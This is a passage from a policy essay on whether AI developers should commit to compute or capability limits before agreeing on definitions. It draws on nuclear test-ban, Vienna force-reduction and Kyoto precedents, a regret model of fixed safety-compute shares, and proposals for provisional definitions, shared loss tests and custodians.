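The argument for committing early is that the danger may arrive before a standard is agreed. If the length of the tasks that models can do keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold during the two years a standard might take to write. The objection is that an early commitment helps only if it changes what developers do. OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute very early, but the team it was meant for apparently never got close to that much.

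Reporting would also produce the data that a good definition needs. The first few disclosures would show which jobs are hard to classify and how much compute they use, so the parties could ignore disputes that don't affect compliance. In the earlier example of a 60% cap, the developer's compliance depended on 250,000 disputed GPU-hours. If only 20,000 had been disputed, it would have complied under any definition.

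There is a good argument for companies committing to report before they commit to a limit. They can be more candid when they have no limit to meet. Once they are under one, they have a reason to describe their work favourably, which makes their reports a poor guide to where the limit should be set.

Bargaining may also be easier while the parties don't know whom a definition will favour. Suppose two developers each spend 5% of their compute on alignment training, and neither knows which will do more of it in two years. Both can consider on the merits whether this training should count towards a compute cap. If one later spends 15%, it will want an exemption, and its rival will probably oppose one.

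Developers may already know too much about who would gain for early commitments to work well. OpenAI and Anthropic had both measured their own models before they argued about loss. Outsiders are guessing too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing rules would favour established companies such as Anthropic over newcomers that can't afford to comply. But no developer knows its position three years from now, so rules that take effect later should be easier to agree on than immediate ones.

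### Reasons to define first

A developer that makes a commitment before the definitions are agreed can decide later what it meant. OpenAI's 20% pledge could be read in very different ways, and OpenAI never said which one it intended. A developer can do this only if no one else interprets the commitment. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a developer could let an outside body read its voluntary commitment the same way.

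An early measure can also be hard to get rid of. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York later put the same threshold into law. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fall below that threshold.

Companies also copy each other's practices. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Zvi worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this can give a company a false impression of how much candidates care about the practice. A poor definition could spread the same way.

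Measures can become entrenched even if developers wait, though. People already use METR's time horizons to talk about AI progress, although no developer has promised to limit them. An eventual standard will probably build on the measures people are used to, and a commitment with a review date may be easier to change than the habit of using a particular measure.

The remaining worry is that a promise with a number in it can give false assurance, satisfying people who would otherwise have demanded something better. Some people made career decisions because they believed Anthropic had bound itself to pause. Whether a promise does harm in this way depends on what would have happened without it. The White House accord did harm if it replaced a law with proper definitions, but it probably did some good if the alternative was nothing, particularly as critics pointed out its weaknesses within days.

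### Leicht's warning about rushed rules

Developers and governments may not get to choose when to act. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI soon, because the speed of progress alarms them or because misuse and loss-of-control incidents keep happening. He argues that people must work out definitions and ways to enforce them now, "or policymakers will reach for a flawed version tomorrow". He thinks the vagueness is already distorting the debate, because opponents attack proposals that nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that wouldn't appear.

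Rushed regulation might take the form of broad bans on new data centres, which Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says could follow a political backlash. Less dramatically, lawmakers might regulate whatever is easiest to define. ChinaTalk reports that US regulation seems to be heading towards longer safety testing before public release. A release date is easy to check, but delaying it doesn't slow capability growth inside the company.

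Leicht's advice doesn't require anyone to commit first, because people can design a mechanism before any developer agrees to use it. The AI Futures Project wrote its August proposals in less than a week, called them tentative and hoped to have a "battle-tested" version within a few months. By November, Lifland had published the proposal for verified compute disclosures.

Designers without data have to guess which hard cases matter, so a mechanism can be ready early and still be flawed. One of the comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* warns that a bad implementation can make things worse. People who oppose slowing AI might add that governments are more likely to use a mechanism that already exists. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests a compromise in which governments avoid overregulating in the short term while they build their capacity to act. For commitments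 about compute, that capacity would have to include officials who have seen real logs, and developers would need a reason to show them.

### A limit of 150 kilotons that was hard to measure

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT). The limit was a political choice, and the delegates left the exact figure to their leaders' summit. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974 76* (2007), a delegate's memoir, a limit high enough to allow a one-megaton test would have been difficult to justify to other countries.

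Neither government could measure the other's tests accurately. Seismologists estimated yield from the strength of the seismic waves, but the rock under the American site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves' energy than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same explosion looked bigger in Kazakhstan. As a rough rule, a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75 to the seismic magnitude. If a Soviet test measured 0.3 magnitudes higher than a Nevada test of the same yield (an illustrative figure), an American analyst using the Nevada formula would estimate a 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 375 kilotons.

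According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty came with a protocol under which the two governments would exchange technical data and test only at designated sites. The data would have helped correct the estimates. But the governments would exchange it only once the treaty was ratified, and the United States was reluctant to ratify a treaty it couldn't verify. In 1976, each government announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime. During the 1980s, the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it.

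A joint experiment in August and September 1988 broke the deadlock. Each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says this let experts assess each other's ways of measuring yield, and that the experiment's success led to ratification. The governments agreed on new verification protocols in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after they signed it.

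This history is the best support for committing first. The gap led to years of accusations and delayed the exchange of data, but the limit appears to have been roughly observed throughout. Crude measurements were good enough to detect a large violation. Even if an estimate was 2.5 times too low, a one-megaton test would have looked like 400 kilotons. The Nuclear Museum also notes that Soviet negotiators raised the possibility of exceeding 150 kilotons by accident, and the two governments agreed that one or two slight breaches a year would lead to consultations and not count as violations.

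### Counting soldiers in Vienna

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna in 1973 about reducing their forces in central Europe. The CIA's *Current Issues in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) Negotiations* (1974) describes the Western aims as making war less likely and reducing the difference in size between the two sides. By the early 1980s the delegations had held 307 plenary meetings, according to Hansard's *Vienna conference disarmament*, a British minister's written answer to Parliament. They had agreed in principle to limit each alliance to 900,000 troops in the region.

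At the Vienna talks, NATO and the Eastern governments could not agree on how many troops the East already had. NZPA-Reuter's *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned* reported in 1976 that, by NATO's count, the Eastern ground armies were larger by more than 150,000 men. The Eastern governments' figures showed rough parity. Suppose NATO counted 1,100,000 Eastern troops and the East counted 950,000. To reach a ceiling of 900,000, the East would have to cut 200,000 troops by NATO's count but only 50,000 by its own.

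NATO insisted on settling the baseline figures before anyone signed. The East had reasons to refuse that better counting methods would not have removed. Bluth, who studied newly available archives, finds that the East was trying to preserve its military advantages while constraining West Germany.

In December 1985 NATO stopped demanding agreed figures in advance. It proposed initial cuts in US and Soviet ground forces, followed by a promise from both alliances not to increase their forces (Reagan Library, 1986). NATO wanted inspections in return. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna* said it was asking for too many, but noted that the negotiators had resolved many other points during the years of arguing about data. In 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Force Reduction Talks Resume in Vienna* reported that the two sides were still far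 apart on verification, even for a first step involving fewer than 20,000 troops.

The talks ended in early 1989 without any reductions. The Warsaw Pact had just published its first detailed figures, which the Los Angeles Times article *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* reported as an admission of a huge advantage in land equipment. By then the figures mattered less. The newspaper's *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* cited a European diplomat who said NATO was now more interested in limits and ways to verify them than in a baseline.

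New talks led to a treaty in November 1990 that limited weapons instead of soldiers. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, for example, and inspectors could check that number without knowing the earlier total. *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms*, a hostile Heritage Foundation critique, had complained that the earlier talks focused on manpower when tanks and aircraft were more destabilising. The negotiators had spent about 15 years on manpower, a poor unit, without ever committing to it, so delaying a commitment did not prevent entrenchment.

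NATO's demand for a baseline gave the East an easy way to avoid cuts, but dropping the demand didn't produce an agreement either. Mikhail Gorbachev's new willingness to reduce Soviet forces probably mattered more than any change in the definitions. Developers that don't want a limit could likewise argue about categories for years.

### Kyoto's targets and the forests

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set emission targets for industrialised countries. Together they were to emit about 5% less greenhouse gas in 2008 to 2012 than in 1990. The negotiators fixed each country's percentage before they had decided how to count the carbon that forests and farmland absorb. Article 3.3 covered new forests and deforestation, but Article 3.4 left a later meeting to decide which other activities would count, and how.

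Once the Kyoto Protocol had set emissions targets, each government could calculate how much a counting rule would help it. A country that had promised to cut its emissions by 6% would have to cut them by only 2% if its existing forests earned it a credit of 4%. Talks in The Hague collapsed in November 2000, largely over how much credit to give for forests. The United States, which had other objections to the protocol, withdrew its support in March 2001.

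The American withdrawal made the bargaining harder for the remaining governments. The protocol could take effect only if the countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% and Russia about 17%, so the protocol now could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. In July 2001, governments meeting in Bonn allowed Russia to count up to 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year from managing its forests. In Marrakesh that November, they raised this to 33 million. Japan could count up to 13 million, nearly two-thirds of the cut it had promised.

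Setting the targets before the rules therefore led to a four-year delay and weaker targets. It also counts against one reason for committing early, which is that bargaining may be easier before the parties know whom a definition favours. Once the numbers are fixed, the parties can work this out. If developers agreed on a 20% cap on capability research and only then discussed exemptions such as alignment training, each could calculate how many GPU-hours it would gain from every exemption.

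In the protocol's favour, its targets gave governments much more reason to develop detailed rules for forests. Governments also finished the main accounting rules more than six years before the first year that counted towards the targets, so the delay did less damage than it would have if the targets had applied from 1998.

### Where AI differs from the treaties

AI developers have much less time. At the recent rate, METR's time horizon would double twelve times in a gap as long as Kyoto's four years, growing about 4,000-fold, if the trend could last that long. Amodei thinks progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026. What people need to measure is also changing. The share of AI's progress that comes from pretraining has changed several times since GPT-4, whereas a kiloton was the same in 1990 as in 1974. Still, the slow part of the nuclear case was mostly political. The two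 governments carried out the joint experiments less than a year after they began talks on verification in November 1987.

The parties would also be companies, at least at first, which has two advantages. Congress could require every American developer to report its compute under one set of categories, whereas neither Washington nor Moscow could order the other to hand over test data. A handful of developers is easier to bring together than the 19 countries in Vienna.

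On the other hand, companies that agree to restrain themselves risk antitrust suits, which governments don't. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also lists trade secrets and directors' fiduciary duties among the legal risks. Companies can merge, fail or lose their lead to a newcomer that had no say in the definitions. A commitment that included Chinese developers would need the two governments' cooperation, which would bring all the difficulties the treaties had.

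The most important difference is that many AI commitments don't refer to a settled physical quantity. Each Soviet test had one true yield, and better instruments could bring the two sides' estimates closer to it. Measurement can't settle whether alignment training is capability research, because the answer depends on how capability research is defined. The Kyoto Protocol raised a similar dispute over forests. Scientists could estimate how much carbon a forest absorbed, but governments had to decide whether it counted toward emissions targets.

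Chip-hours are more like kilotons than measures of capability are, because two auditors who disagree about how many hours a developer's H100s ran can check the meters and logs until they find the mistake. The Test Ban Treaty is therefore a good precedent for committing early to a limit on a company's total compute, but a poor one for committing early to a cap on capability research.

### Gan's model of an early commitment

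Gan also uses the economic model to test whether a regulator can set the share of compute for safety research before anyone knows how well that research will work.

At full speed, the AI company in the model uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. The regulator wants to lower the risk of catastrophe but faces two restrictions. In the main case, customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the period of rapid progress, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The regulator must choose constant shares of compute that meet both restrictions under 13 assumptions about safety research.

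Gan compares each choice with the one a regulator would have made with full knowledge. The difference in the probability of catastrophe is called regret, and the regulator picks the shares whose worst regret is smallest. If customers can use all the compute that becomes free once capability research is finished, the regulator keeps capability research at 50%, gives safety 14.5% and leaves customers 35.5%. These are some of the results:

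| How safety research turns out | Risk at full speed | Risk with the fixed shares | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as in the baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.0 points |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.0 points |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0.0 points |
| Partly obsolete as models get stronger | 87.4% | 77.1% | 0.0 points |
| Also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 points |

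The regret is so small in most cases because the regulator doesn't need to know how well safety research works to calculate how much of it customers can fund. Gan assumes that the value customers get rises with the square root of the compute they receive, so the loss from a smaller customer share is:

> value lost = 1 − √(new customer share / old customer share)

For a loss of 11.5%, the customer share falls from 45% to about 35.2%, which leaves 14.8% for safety. Gan's search uses steps of half a percentage point, so the highest share it can test is 14.5%. That share reduces the risk a lot if safety research is productive and a little if it is unproductive. In both cases the regulator does best to choose the largest safety share the restriction allows.

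The result holds fairly widely within the model. Under the ten of the 13 assumptions in which safety work doesn't advance capability, regret never exceeds 0.28 percentage points, even with other restrictions on customers' losses or less use for the freed compute. When Gan also changed other inputs, such as how quickly AI progresses, the highest regret was 1.13 points.

The result fails when safety work also improves capabilities. In those cases, Gan assumes that an hour of safety compute does a fifth as much for capability as an hour of capability research. Better models then arrive sooner, which offsets some of customers' losses. A regulator who knew this could take more compute from customers for safety, but one who must choose before knowing can't risk breaking the restriction. The worst regret is 5.9 points, and it falls to zero if the regulator learns in advance whether safety work advances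 capability. Learning whether safety research is unproductive doesn't reduce it.

Shares with low regret can still leave a high risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the fixed shares leave a 96.8% chance of catastrophe, even though no other constant shares on Gan's grid would do better. The regret figures also leave out the added risk from keeping the shares constant. In the baseline, the best constant shares that customers can fund bring the risk down to 57.7%, compared with the 51% that Gan gets by spending more of the safety compute early.

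A promise to limit the risk itself would be harder to make in advance. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers, among other rules, a ceiling on the risk at every moment, again assuming that the regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is. Its simulations enforce the ceiling by slowing development and moving the compute to safety research. If that research turned out to be weak, the slowdown would have to last longer, so a company couldn't know beforehand how long a slowdown it had agreed to, whereas it would know its obligation under a fixed share from the first day.

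Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the shares. Developers are a long way from meeting that assumption. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute goes to safety, but Gan notes that the estimate comes from staff's best-effort labels for a single week. The model therefore supports committing before anyone knows which safety research will work, but it doesn't show that the parties can commit before agreeing on what counts as safety research.

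## Writing provisional definitions and replacing them with a standard

Developers can make commitments before there is a final answer on what counts as safety research. A commitment can use a provisional definition, which binds the developer until a named procedure replaces it.

### Six drafting devices

Suppose a developer has promised to use a smaller share of its compute for capability research. Each of these clauses would help the promise work despite an imperfect definition, but each creates a new problem.

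| Device | Sample clause | Failure it prevents | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated interim definition | "Until December 31, 2027, capability research means the types of job in the attached list." | Nobody starts, because the talks aren't finished | The parties keep renewing the list and never improve it |
| Two definitions at once | "We will report our share with and without alignment training." | The developer hides a rise by moving work across a disputed line | The developer quotes whichever figure looks better |
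| Strictest of several measures | "The limit applies once a model passes any of these three thresholds." | Models improve in a way that one measure misses | False alarms multiply, and the least reliable measure can decide the outcome |
| Preserved raw records | "We will keep every job log for five years." | Nobody can recalculate old figures | The logs become a target for thieves and for lawyers in unrelated cases |
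| Named adjudicator | "This body will rule on disputed jobs within 30 days." | Each party rules in its own favour | Everyone lobbies one body, or fights over who sits on it |
| Deadline with a default | "If we have no new definition by then, all disputed work counts." | Talks go on for ever | Whoever likes the default stops negotiating |

Interim definitions tend to last. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists as defunct, set a threshold of 10^26 operations to apply until the Commerce Department decided which models developers had to report. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when the order ended four months later. The interim threshold was therefore the only one the order ever had, and it survived in state law.

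A newer stopgap comes from The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a September 29 order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term has the meaning an existing statute gives the old one. The president's science adviser had 60 days to send him a proposed definition, but that deadline applies only to the proposal, and only Congress can change the statute, so the interim meaning could stay in force indefinitely. The order sensibly doesn't require agencies to alter earlier regulations or contracts, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*.

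Reporting under two definitions works best when both figures come from the same logs and appear in the same table. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own, which he describes as one submission for the law and another "for real". Separate documents with separate readers can diverge without anyone noticing. In the earlier example of a developer whose capability share was either 50% or 75%, depending on the definition, a good report would show both numbers and explain the difference: 13 points from alignment training, 7 from evaluations that became training tasks and 5 from safety staff's coding agents.

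A rule that applies the strictest of several measures would have helped with the models that loss alone misranks. A limit that took effect when loss fell below 0.89, or when a score on Anthropic's version of the ECI passed 140, would have caught GPT-4.5 by the first test and o1 and o3 by the second. But if each of three independent measures has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 27%. Such a rule is therefore better suited to triggering extra testing than to halting training.

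Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research shows why a commitment needs an adjudicator. After METR published its assessment in November, Ajeya Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of it and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted by Zvi). Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. If that analysis disagrees with Cotra's reading, no outsider has the power to settle the matter. An adjudicator should be able to rule on whether a case falls within the definition, but not to change the limit, because the power to change it would attract far more lobbying.

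The EU's AI Act combines a deadline with a default. Developers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice to show that they comply, until a formal European standard replaces it. If the drafters had not finished the code by August 2, 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself. They published it on July 10, so the default may have helped, although they had already missed a deadline in May.

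A default pushes the parties to agree on a standard only if the party that can stall the talks dislikes that default. If disputed work counts as covered by the commitment by default, the developer has a strong reason to finish the talks, but a rival that gains from the developer's restraint may not. Having the adjudicator choose between the two sides' final proposals would give both sides a reason to make moderate ones.

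### A cut of a fifth when the baseline moves

Suppose a developer used 1,000,000 GPU-hours in the first quarter of 2027. Undisputed capability research took 500,000 of them and disputed work took 250,000. The provisional definition leaves out the disputed work, so the baseline capability share is 50%. The developer promises to cut that share by a fifth from January 2028, which caps it at 40%. In July 2028, a new definition that includes the disputed work takes effect.

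| | Provisional definition | New definition, cap recalculated | New definition, cap left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline share | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Cap | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Cut from the baseline | 20% | 20% | 47% |

Recalculating the cap when the definition broadens keeps the promised cut at a fifth. Otherwise, the promise becomes a cut of almost half. The developer would reasonably refuse that, and would oppose any broader definition in future.

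Even so, a recalculated cap can allow more plain capability research than the provisional one did. The provisional definition limited that research to 400,000 hours. Under the new cap of 60%, the developer could put it back to 500,000 by cutting the disputed work from 250,000 hours to 100,000. The simplest protection is to keep both caps for a year or two, so that the developer has to stay within 40% by the old definition and 60% by the new one. With 400,000 hours of plain capability research, it could still use 200,000 for alignment training and the rest of the disputed work.

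The new baseline of 75% has to come from the logs for early 2027. If the developer had kept only its published totals (50% capability research, 5% idle and 45% everything else), the true baseline under the new definition could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and the cap anywhere from 40% to 76%. The code and dataset names in Dean and Larsen's log are roughly what an auditor needs to reclassify a job a year later. The ambiguous "evals.py" job in their sample used 12,400 GPU-hours, which a summary table would have permanently assigned to one category.

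Some gaps will remain because the developer keeps no transcripts for certain customers. The parties should decide in advance how to count the hours without transcripts. The developer should also give the auditor a hash of the log at the end of each quarter, so that the auditor can detect any later edits.

A developer that has lost its old logs might propose measuring its share under both definitions in a later quarter and scaling up the old baseline by the ratio. Suppose it now uses 400,000 of its 1,000,000 hours for plain capability research and 260,000 for disputed work. Its share is 40% under the old definition and 66% under the new one, a ratio of 1.65. Multiplying the old baseline of 50% by 1.65 gives 82.5%, and a fifth less than that is a cap of 66%, which the developer meets. The original logs would have given a cap of 60%, so the developer is actually in breach. Any developer that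 meets the old cap will also meet a new one calculated from the same quarter's ratio, however much disputed work it has added.

A developer could also exploit the timing of a change. Suppose the parties narrow the definition just before the first audit by leaving out data filtering, which took 100,000 of the 500,000 hours. A developer that has cut nothing would now report 40% and pass, unless someone recalculated the cap as 32%. A new baseline would be even easier to exploit. If the parties agreed in June to measure it from July to September, the developer could bring forward experiments it had planned for the winter, raise its share from 75% to 85% and get a cap of 68%.

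Three rules would remove most of these gains. First, the baseline quarter never moves, and it must have ended before anyone proposed the change. Second, a new definition takes effect at the start of a reporting period, with at least one full period's notice. Third, verdicts already reached do not change. An auditor should also hold a copy of the baseline from the first day, which would have answered the objection from Tech Trenches about the unseen start date of Anthropic's six-week delay.

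### A standard for measuring loss

A provisional definition can be one sentence long, but the standard that replaces it needs enough detail for two people working independently to get the same number. The standard has six parts, shown here for a shared test of pretraining loss.

| Part | In a shared loss test |
|---|---|
| Definition | Total loss on the test text divided by its length in bytes, for the copy of the model saved at the end of pretraining |
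| Procedure | How much preceding text the model sees, the numerical precision, and whose software runs the test |
| Reference data | Secret text in fixed proportions of code and prose, and an older public model that the custodian tests on the same text |
| Stated uncertainty | A margin of error, and whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the edge of the margin |
| Custodian | A body that holds the text, runs the test and publishes the result |
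| Version rules | A number for each edition, a period when two editions overlap, and a way to convert old limits |

Such a test doesn't exist yet. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers different laboratories' scores not directly comparable.

The custodian's main difficulty is that it can't give its text to the developer, and the developer won't hand over its model. They could run the test on an isolated computer at the developer's site. The custodian would load the text, run the model on it, wipe the machine, and leave with the total loss and the number of bytes.

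The custodian would have to run the model's weights with software it had inspected. If the developer only answered queries, it could mix random guessing into every prediction. With 10% guessing, the model gives the right token about nine-tenths of its usual probability, and the loss per token rises by roughly 0.1. A model with a loss of 0.70 would then appear to have a loss of about 0.80, and the developer could remove the guessing as soon as the custodian left.

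The custodian needs more text if the limit has to be more precise. If one token's loss has a standard deviation of 2 and the text is equivalent to 100,000 independent tokens, the 95% margin of error on the average loss is about 0.012 per token, or roughly a month of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate. Neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so the text might need a million tokens to be equivalent to 100,000 independent ones.

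Every test also risks leaking the text, so the custodian would replace it from time to time. The new text will be slightly easier or harder than the old, which is why the reference data include an older public model. If that model's loss is 0.25 per byte on the old text and 0.26 on the new, the custodian subtracts 0.01 from everyone's new results. This correction becomes less reliable as the public model ages. In a few years, its loss may be higher on the new text because the text mentions software written after the model was trained but well covered in newer models' training data. The custodian would then subtract too much and make the newer models look stronger than they are. It should therefore replace the public model too, after running the old and new public models on the same text.

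Benchmarks need a longer procedure because it also has to specify the harness, settings and scoring. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a personal blog post, explains that some scores count a model as successful if any of its tries works, and others only if all of them do. A model that solves a task 70% of the time and gets five independent tries will succeed at least once in 99.8% of cases, but all five times in only 17%.

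Adjusting for guesswork also changes the number. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* rescales scores on one benchmark, WeirdML V2, so that guessing earns 0% and the highest achievable score counts as 100%. On a test where guessing gets 25% and the highest achievable score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%. The paper also prepares its data in four ways, including counting only models that set a record on release and counting only the main numbered models from three developers. A commitment about the pace of progress would have to specify which of these ways to use.

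The custodian's funding matters most when its data are secret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, acknowledges funding from Google DeepMind. Its code is public, so a reader who doubts the index can recalculate it, but nobody could do that with a secret text. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, which caused a row when it became known in January 2025. A custodian of the loss test should not take money from any single developer or show its text to any of them.

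### Corrections that change the verdict

Even good measures contain mistakes, and correcting them can turn a breach into compliance. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, from March 2026, corrected METR's time horizon estimates, lowering those of recent models by up to 20%. If a developer had promised to stay below 10 hours and its model had measured 11.5, a 20% correction would lower the figure to 9.2 and put the developer within its limit without it having changed anything.

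The correction can also change whether a promise about growth counts as kept, because it didn't affect every model equally. If a baseline model's horizon stayed at 5 hours while a newer model's fell from 11 to 8.8, the growth between them would fall from 2.2 times to less than 1.8, and a broken promise not to double the horizon would now count as kept.

Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath in June 2026 could have the opposite effect. The revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. Wrong answer keys lower the scores of models that solve the problems correctly. Suppose a fifth of the keys were wrong and a model could solve 60% of the problems. It would score about 48% on the old version and 60% on the corrected one, which would put a developer under a 50% cap in breach even though the model had not changed.

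A commitment that names "FrontierMath" or "METR's time horizon" without a version lets each side choose the version it prefers. Freezing the old version would prevent this but keep everyone using a test with known errors. A better rule, when a benchmark is corrected, is to retest the baseline and current models on the new version, recalculate any relative limit, and give the developer one reporting period to adjust. If the correction shows that a model is over an absolute limit, extra monitoring should begin at once, because the model was already that capable before the correction. Penalizing the developer would be unfair, since it relied on the official number.

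Retesting requires old models as well as old logs. OpenAI reports GPT-3.5's loss on its current main test text, which puts a model from 2022 on the same scale as models from 2026. A developer couldn't do this if it had deleted the old weights, so a commitment should require developers to keep them.

### Who could write the standard

The companies that signed the White House accord are most directly responsible, because they promised to meet regularly and establish standards. In a post that thezvi quotes, Altman presented OpenAI's loss figures as a way to further that promise. Twelve days later Kaplan argued that a limit on loss was not enough, so two of the six companies publicly disagreed about the first measure anyone had proposed. Some large companies also did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's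 chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended without signing.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would bring Microsoft in. Its technical report on capability assessments describes how to run several kinds of test. In one, novices simulate some steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help, and testers measure how much the model improves their success. The report is useful groundwork for a standard's test procedure. However, the thresholds come from each developer's own safety framework, and a body run by developers would have trouble persuading outsiders that the thresholds it set were strict.

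Government institutes are better placed to be custodians. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests unreleased models and publishes Inspect, free software that gives testers a common harness. In December 2025 the international network of such institutes added "measurement" to its name. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long sold reference materials, which are samples of certified composition that laboratories use to check their instruments. A secret text would be a more unusual product, because it loses its value once a customer has seen it. A rival government also might not trust NIST, which answers to an administration that opposes slowing AI. Arnold & Porter report that NIST is now updating its communications to use the new official vocabulary.

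Formal standards bodies have the most experience of consultation, voting and revision. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, but it covers how an organisation manages AI and does not measure a model's capability. The European bodies writing standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems missed their original deadline of April 2025. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double 15 times between reviews.

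Independent evaluators have done most of the measuring. METR and Epoch AI publish their methods, admit mistakes and revise their figures within months. Epoch AI's record of chip users is a good model for documenting a standard. Its changelog starts with the first release on September 3, 2026, which included 90% intervals and every intermediate quantity behind the estimates. But Epoch AI says it has no general definition of a "frontier AI" use of compute. Evaluators can't arrive at a definition by measuring, and nobody has given them the authority to set one.

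Splitting the work among several bodies looks more promising than giving it all to one. Evaluators could write the procedure, a government institute could keep the secret text and run the test, and the signatories could agree on the limit. A formal standards body could take over once the procedure had stopped changing every few months. Letting the companies control both the measure and the limit would be the riskiest arrangement, because a small change to the measure can quietly loosen the limit.

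### Changing a definition that is already law

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold without a new law, to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so a shared loss test could enter EU law as an indicator alongside compute. The European Parliament or the Council of member states can block such changes within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

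California's procedure is slower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The first review is due by January 1, 2027. Legislators would then have to pass a bill, which would normally take effect the following January, so a definition that was out of date in early 2027 would remain in force until 2028 even if everyone agreed on its replacement.

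The department's instructions are more useful than its powers. They require it to consider whether a developer can tell before training that a definition will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Those would be good tests for a voluntary definition too. A definition based on a share of compute fails the second test unless outsiders can see the logs.

A voluntary definition can also gain legal force without legislation. Hindustan Times reports that the accord's signatories left open the possibility that their measures would later become law. Arnold & Porter say such commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care might look at the definitions competitors were using, even provisional ones. Developers therefore have a reason to put an expiry date and a version number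 on even tentative drafts.
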